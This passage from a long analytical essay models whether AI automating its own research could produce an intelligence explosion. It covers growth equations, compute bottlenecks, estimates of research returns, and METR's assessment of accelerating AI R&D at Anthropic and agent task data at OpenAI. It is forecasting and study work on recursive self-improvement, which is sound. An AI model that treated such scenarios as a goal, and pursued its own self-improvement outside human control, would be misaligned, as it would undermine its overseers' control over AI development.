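Now suppose that hardware is fixed. If the research input is constant too, the solution is

A(t) = (A₀^β + β·δ·R^λ·t)^(1/β)

In the long run, A grows like time raised to the power 1/β, so it rises in a straight line if β is 1 and with the square of time if β is 0.5. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The growth is slower than exponential because the percentage rate keeps falling, but unlike an S-curve, it has no ceiling.

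A research input that grows exponentially keeps A growing exponentially. The growth rate of A settles where R^λ and A^β grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Moore's law worked roughly like this while chip companies kept multiplying their research staff. With fixed hardware, AI companies would also have to keep multiplying theirs, and they would eventually run out of people to hire.

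AI systems could supply the research input instead. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Writing R as cA gives

growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth now slows if λ/β is below 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and becomes superexponential if it is above 1. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling always takes one year:

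| Research input | λ/β | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 8.4× | 21× |
| Rises with A | 0.75 | 16× | 95× |
| Rises with A | 1 | 32× | 1,024× |
| Rises with A | 1.2 | 59× | about 65,000× |

### What would end superexponential growth

The last row of the table reaches infinity after just under 15 years, so physical limits would have to end that growth sooner. A fixed stock of chips can do only a finite number of operations, and every algorithm needs at least some operations to produce a result. But Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a curve could still fit for a while, and that capability might rise enormously even in a short time.

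Ord also objects to treating the feedback as continuous. An AI system has to design and train a successor before the successor can help with research. If every round takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so A can't become infinite however much each round adds. For example, growth proportional to the square of A reaches infinity in finite time in a continuous model, but is only doubly exponential in fixed steps. A could reach infinity only if the rounds kept shortening quickly enough, and training runs can't shrink forever. Progress could still be very fast, since doubly exponential growth is far faster than exponential.

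Jones's equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. He adds a limit that rises as people or AI systems develop better tools for dividing and coordinating research. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. Slower improvement would delay an explosion, and if it were slow enough, automation would raise the growth rate but not keep it rising. Hardly anybody has tried to measure how fast these tools improve.

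### If compute for experiments is the bottleneck

The table assumes that AI researchers can speed up research without any more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that only compute for experiments limits the search for better algorithms. In their model R is experimental compute, and extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. They then get

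growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute)

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, this simplifies to

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that s is constant. If so, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, and halving one halves the other. They estimate s at about 0.45 and cite 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year when compute grows fourfold, which is close to METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles each year, horizons grow about 1.85-fold.

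To check that s is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for models that had too little or too much training text for their size. The lines flattened slightly at the top.

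The check supports only part of the model. It suggests that horizons lengthen at a steady rate as training compute grows, but it doesn't test whether experiments are the bottleneck in finding new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues accept that other models would pass it too. Most of the horizons the check used were estimated from other benchmarks.

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which grow at about the old rate until 2028 and then slow. AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute stayed on trend. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. When the researchers accounted for the flattening at the top of their lines, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

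The projected dates already look too late. Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. A horizon of one working month is 3.4 doublings beyond that, which would take less than two years even at 196 days per doubling. Horizon growth has sped up since 2024 with no known matching speed-up in compute growth, so the two haven't stayed proportional. The warning about a slowdown after 2028 could still be right, because a burst of new methods such as reasoning can make horizons grow faster than compute for a while, even if algorithmic research still depends on compute for experiments.

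The forecast is no evidence against a software feedback loop, because the model rules one out from the start. Whitfill and colleagues say so themselves, and present their results as valid only if compute really is the bottleneck, or until a loop begins. In an appendix they add human researchers to the equation, and halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. (They give researchers a weight of 0.67, which in the source they cite is the weight of compute. Swapping the weights would bring the result closer to 50%.)

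### Can researchers replace compute?

The dispute between these two views is about the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. When σ is above 1, either can largely replace the other.

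The usual formula for combining compute K and labour L is

R = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ),  with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

in which γ is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour becomes unlimited, and R can never exceed γ^(1/ρ)·K. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, the most that unlimited labour can do is this:

| σ | Largest possible increase in research input |
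|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.7 | 5× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.9 | 512× |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 times for ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. This bottleneck would rule out endless acceleration, but progress could still speed up suddenly, with a year's worth taking about 12 days.

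Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each value of σ implies once AI can do a researcher's job. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when λ > β, as in the simple case. If σ is 1, growth explodes when (1−γ)λ > β, because only labour's share of λ counts. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative β implausible, because even a team of human researchers of constant size would then produce an explosion.

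They tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and they estimated how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

They then allowed for the growth of the models themselves. A researcher with ten times the compute can't run more full-sized experiments if the leading models also need ten times as much. So they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would mean that extra labour is almost useless without more experiments.

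Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of experiments in the second version is therefore constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so its nearly perfect fit doesn't make the result more credible. According to a later estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

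The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold that matters. I'd treat σ as unknown.

Henry Josephson's study for Epoch AI gives limited support to the case for a compute bottleneck, since it found that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to find and check. But AI systems might become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In the second version of the Whitfill and Wu model, a fixed ability to do this changes nothing, but an improving one would work like a growing supply of experiments.

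Researchers may also have found so many scale-dependent methods because they expected to have more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a long compute shortage would lead them to look for methods that work well in small training runs. That seems likely to some extent, since university laboratories already work this way, but those methods may not offer equally large gains.

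### Estimates of λ/β

If labour can replace compute, the outcome depends on λ/β. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input, as the equation for a steadily growing input allows. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this in two ways, counting research papers in one and OpenAI's staff and compute in the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a new estimate and collects earlier ones, including those of Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess and of Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision:

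| Source | Area | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.95 | |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
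| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Nearly every range includes 1. Ho and Whitfill, who made half of these estimates, openly acknowledge weaknesses in the data. Counts of papers on language miss ideas from other fields, such as a component of the transformer borrowed from image research. Company figures leave out universities. If total research input grew more slowly than input at the leading companies, the true λ/β is higher than estimates based on company figures.

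Accounting for scale-dependent gains lowers the estimate of λ/β instead, because some of the measured efficiency growth wouldn't have happened without growing compute. Tadepalli quotes an estimate that the scale-independent part grew by only about 9% a year. Dividing that by his figure for the growth of research staff gives a λ/β of about 0.1, far too low for a feedback loop on fixed hardware.

The OpenAI figures also show what a hardware slowdown would do if AI contributed no labour of its own. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithms became three times as efficient. They give compute a weight of two-thirds because that is roughly its share of research spending, and they set σ to 1. Suppose that spending on chips then freezes, but better chips still add 49% a year:

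| Growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 3.7×, staff 2.3× | 3.0× | 11× |
| Compute 1.49×, staff 2.3× | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| Compute 1.49×, staff constant | 1.3× | 1.9× |

In the last two rows, better software would keep growth exponential but at a much lower rate, because software progress slows when hardware growth slows. If compute and staff both stopped growing, A would grow only as a power of time.

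A feedback loop could prevent this, but it is harder to start when experiments need compute. With these weights, more AI researchers increase only a third of the research input, so a third of λ/β must exceed 1 for the loop to start. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1 when divided by three. Only the top of the range for language models, 3.21, stays above 1, at 1.07.

### How strong the loop is now

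Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists whose paper appeared in September 2026, try to measure the feedback loop as it operates today, before AI has taken over research. They call growth self-sustaining if it would speed up with no increase in staff or compute, which requires

λ/β × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They set λ/β at 1, so each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must double effective research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

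The closest thing to a measurement is a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity, so productivity rose by about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, an increase of 4.5 points would raise research effort by nearly half rather than double it, so the loop would add to growth but not sustain it.

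Even the 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as the METR trial of software developers showed, and writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is worth more now than before. The faster improvement of Anthropic's models since late 2025 is consistent with that, although growing budgets could also explain it.

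The conclusion also depends on setting λ/β at 1. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the same survey would put the loop just above that threshold. Writing for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also describes how a loop could start and then fade. If AI can improve only one part of a training method, the other parts eventually limit progress. Work on kernels is a likely example, because AI can easily check whether a program runs faster, but the chip's peak speed caps the gain.

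METR found diminishing returns of this sort in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they are weak evidence of what newer models could do.

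Hardware might also grow if AI earns enough to pay for more of it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add this economic loop to the technological one. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Their column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks if automation spreads evenly across the economy. Both results assume that σ is 1, so the work only people can do never becomes a hard limit. The column says that such bottlenecks are important, but that growth could still explode if AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. The six-year figure is best read as showing how powerful the loops are when nothing obstructs them.

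### Using models with uncertain parameters

Tadepalli's model shows most clearly how much is uncertain. It separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips is spread over more and more tasks, and efficiency gains alone still leave research limited by how fast people can do the tasks AI can't.

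He measures efficiency by its growth relative to research staff, which gives the 1.07 in the table of estimates. For capability he uses METR's time horizons. In a sample of 96 METR tasks, the hours of work decline with task length at a rate that implies each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting score is 3.45, well above the required 1. The capability estimate is more doubtful than the efficiency estimate, because METR chose its tasks to test AI and not to represent researchers' daily work.

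Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, and his model leaves out compute for experiments, so the true figure is lower if experiments are a bottleneck. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person, which would raise the figure.

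A result so close to half is useless as a forecast, but the simulation does show that measuring the rate of efficiency growth would help most. Progress never kept accelerating in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

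The models also show that even fully automated research slows down when λ/β is below 1. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Growth doesn't have to fade just because ideas get harder to find, either. They get harder to find in every row of the table of growth rates, including the one that grows 65,000-fold.

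Better statistical analysis of past data is unlikely to settle the matter, because compute, staff and efficiency all rose together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents for a fixed time, to see when extra agents just repeat one another's work. AI companies could help more cheaply by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to AI labour.

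## Observations from inside AI companies

AI companies hold much of the data that the economic models lack, such as unreleased AI models' scores and the share of research that AI agents already do. They released some of it in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to its records but made little of them public, while OpenAI and Google published their own figures.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

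METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal estimates of algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics.

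METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October.

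Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in the rate of improvement before or after it. The unreleased internal models make that reading hard to defend, because they continue the steeper trend.

Because the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, gaining points 1.9 times as fast means horizons double in roughly half the time. One change of slope can't establish superexponential growth, although METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

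METR's overall judgment is less precise than the index. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR says in the German reprint of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would have seemed unlikely beforehand, given diminishing returns and the field's dependence on growing compute. The finding is slightly more credible because it went against METR's own expectations.

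### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions were still a small part of the work, though METR expects them to matter more soon.

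If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), not twice as fast.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's central estimates are consistent with that statement, even for October. But after also reading a private version of the report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

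METR gives several reasons why its estimate may be too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If the company's normal rate were 30% higher than METR's baseline, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects, and more automation could speed up progress again.

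METR also looked for obstacles and found no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they got more detailed information, and they say they aren't confident in their conclusions.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

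Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and adds that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

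His reason is plausible, but it leaves outsiders with a growth rate and very little evidence for testing the explanation of it. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, which is some reassurance about motive. The interpretation is still uncertain, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. The 1.9 is therefore much better supported than the 80%.

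### Claims of twelve-fold productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a speedup for individuals doesn't imply an equal speedup for the company. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it objected to the size of a staff survey and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things.

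A question about trade-offs gives a much smaller number. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team that would accept 60 people with agents in place of 100 without them values the agents as much as a two-thirds increase in staff, a multiplier of about 1.7. The question is still hypothetical, with no money at stake, and OpenAI's staff were judging different models. But the gap between 1.7 and 12 shows how much a question's wording can affect the answer.

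In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for himself and not for METR, applied several standard economic models to the eight-fold figure and found with each that a researcher's output had more than doubled. He had to assume that each line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If Claude uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eight-fold increase in code represents only a four-fold increase in work done. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

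### Spending as a rival explanation

Increased spending is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that a faster rise in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

This conflicts with METR's attribution less than it seems to. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and AI agents. Money spent on agents counts as extra spending in one analysis and as a contribution from AI in the other. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 per researcher, probably more than many of them earn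 in salary.

Separating the explanations would require knowing how much faster Anthropic would have moved if it had spent its agent budget on people or experiments instead. Nobody outside the company can work that out from public information. If the spending explanation is right, the acceleration will last only as long as budgets keep rising.

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration consisted of catching up with the leading companies. OpenAI's figures give him some support. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI puts the rate for the whole frontier since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, far short of double. The comparison is rough because it sets one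 company's scores against the whole field's over a different period. But OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if AI assistance alone were enough to double the pace, OpenAI's scores should show a similar acceleration.

### What agents complete at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its agents' daily work than any other company. In a September post, it reported that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked less than the people. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown a great deal.

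To find out whether the agents succeed, OpenAI has an AI system read the records of their sessions and classify the outcome. It sorts the tasks by how long a person would need for them. In November OpenAI reported that between March and October the success rate had risen from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures count only tasks that agents finish on their own. That condition matters because, according to the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

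The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Task for the agent | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

This unevenness makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Its September post suggests a shift toward technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, where use of agents grew especially strongly between January and August. If a fifth of all tasks moved from the bottom row to the top one, the average would rise by 11 percentage points, nearly half of the observed increase, without any improvement in the models. But researchers were also delegating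 more ambitious work over the same months, which would lower the average, and OpenAI's figures don't show which effect was larger.

People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited every core idea to people. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking before anyone uses much compute on it.

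None of this measures the speed of research itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more activity doesn't establish faster scientific progress. In September, OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used that chart and OpenAI's monthly data to estimate the length of real tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting a capability index into a time horizon gives about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

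He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He doesn't mention adjusting the other company's figure, so the two aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI's headline percentages allow a rough check. Take the middle of each band, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month. The curve then gives the length at any success rate:

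| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Growth in seven months | 2.6× | 1.3× |

The October figure for 80% agrees with Naam's partly by luck, because he started from more data and then adjusted it. Both 80% figures also come from extending a curve drawn through tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so a small error in the percentages would change them a lot. Even so, they suggest that his estimate is roughly right.

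Naam also claims that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, but the evidence depends on which success rate is used. He cites a rule of thumb that every five-point gain on the Epoch index doubles the 80% time horizon. At OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year, its horizon should have grown 3.8-fold in seven months. The 80% length in the table grew only 1.3-fold, which supports his claim. The 50% length grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the rule predicts but well within METR's benchmark range of 89 to 196 days.

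OpenAI's data on real work show that agents are getting much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but only slightly better at completing short ones nearly every time.

### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

Part of the difference comes from comparing figures at different success rates. METR's best-known time horizons are for 50% success, and its 80% horizons are far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because both sides of each ratio use 80%.

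The human times explain more of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to the particular problem, whereas an OpenAI researcher's task belongs to a familiar project. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. The same task might then count as two and a half hours on the benchmark but 15 minutes inside a company. If the full factor of ten applied, a three- or four-fold gap would remain.

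The messiness of real work could account for the rest. Suppose 15% of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a request nobody could have understood. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the others (0.80 ÷ 0.85). With a steepness of 1 in METR's formula, this cuts the 80% horizon by three quarters but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

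If agents could not complete a fixed share of requests, real time horizons would be shorter but would grow just as fast. The gap at 80% success seems to have widened at OpenAI. For that to happen, either the share must rise or success must depend less on task length than before. Either could happen if researchers give agents vaguer tasks as the agents improve.

Some kinds of messiness are harder for a better model to overcome than a badly worded request. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team centred at Princeton gave leading agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor data. They left more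 than half of their budget for running AI models unspent, and answered criticism mostly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the failures fit OpenAI's complaints about research taste, and a benchmark with automatic scoring would rarely catch them. Fast progress on METR's tasks is therefore compatible with short horizons in daily work.

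### Capability growth without faster compute growth

METR's finding fits poorly with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Anthropic's index sped up 1.9-fold, and METR is confident that training compute didn't speed up to match.

The model has one way out, because it also includes compute for experiments. With the values its authors use, training compute supplies about 51% of capability growth and better algorithms the other 49%. If training compute keeps its old pace, the algorithms must improve almost three times as fast as before to produce the observed total:

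0.51 + 0.49 × 2.85 ≈ 1.9

Only experimental compute drives algorithms in this model, so its growth rate must rise by the same factor of 2.85. If it used to grow fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 50-fold (4^2.85). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute grows fourfold a year, so experimental compute could not grow that fast for long. At the lower end of METR's interval, an acceleration of 1.5, experimental compute would still have to grow about 17-fold a year.

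A sudden shift of chips from other uses to experiments could achieve more in the short run. If λ is 1 in the research equation, nearly tripling experimental compute relative to its trend would immediately nearly triple the pace of algorithmic progress, but the effect would fade as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic may have made such a shift, which would fit Imas and Garicano's account. But METR had data on Anthropic's compute and still credited AI with most of the acceleration. The strict version of the model, in which extra research labour achieves nothing without extra chips, now looks doubtful.

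Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one-third in research and compute two-thirds. With those weights, AI labour alone could make algorithms improve 2.85 times as fast only if it multiplied total research labour by about 23 (2.85³), which is more than even the twelve-fold claims on Slack. Either labour counts for more than a third, or money, new methods and a slow baseline explain a good part of the speedup, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

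The observations also don't test the model's main forecast. Whitfill and colleagues asked what happens when compute growth slows, but Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly throughout METR's assessment. A company with plenty of chips can show that AI helps its researchers get more out of them, but not how long that improvement would last if it stopped getting new chips. METR also looked for bottlenecks only twelve months ahead.

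## Growth as a result of investment and political decisions

Anthropic has plenty of chips because investors and customers keep paying for them and no government has banned the company from using them. Both conditions could change, but the pace of AI is a matter of choice only if the people involved could really decide differently.

### Lanier's case against determinism

Technological determinism treats technology as an autonomous force that drives social change. *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature* contrasts it with voluntarism, the view that the use of technology depends on human choices. Lanier (2000) attacked determinism in *One Half a Manifesto*. He objected to colleagues who believed that computers were improving so fast that they would overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020. He accused them, as he accused Marxists, of a "doctrine of historical predestination".

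Lanier's argument is partly technical. Before computers can design their own successors, somebody has to write the software that starts the process, and in 2000 he saw no sign that anybody could. Large programs break for reasons their makers can't always find, and old code is hard to replace. He doubted that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and concluded that humans would stay in control, "for better or for worse".

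The technical part has aged badly, because the unforeseen achievements have since happened. Developers learned to train capable systems instead of writing them line by line, and those systems now write software. But the political part doesn't depend on software being bad. An AI that could design its successor would still need chips, electricity and permission to use them, and people currently control all three. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, writing that the present trend, given enough compute, points to AI that can develop its own successor, but that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". The same post listed chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the possible limits on progress, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*.

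Lanier also thought the belief changed how people behave. His example was people who borrow money they don't need to get a better score from a crude credit-rating program. Investors who consider AI growth inevitable will fund it, which helps produce that growth, much as the chip industry's roadmaps helped sustain Moore's law.

### The competition argument

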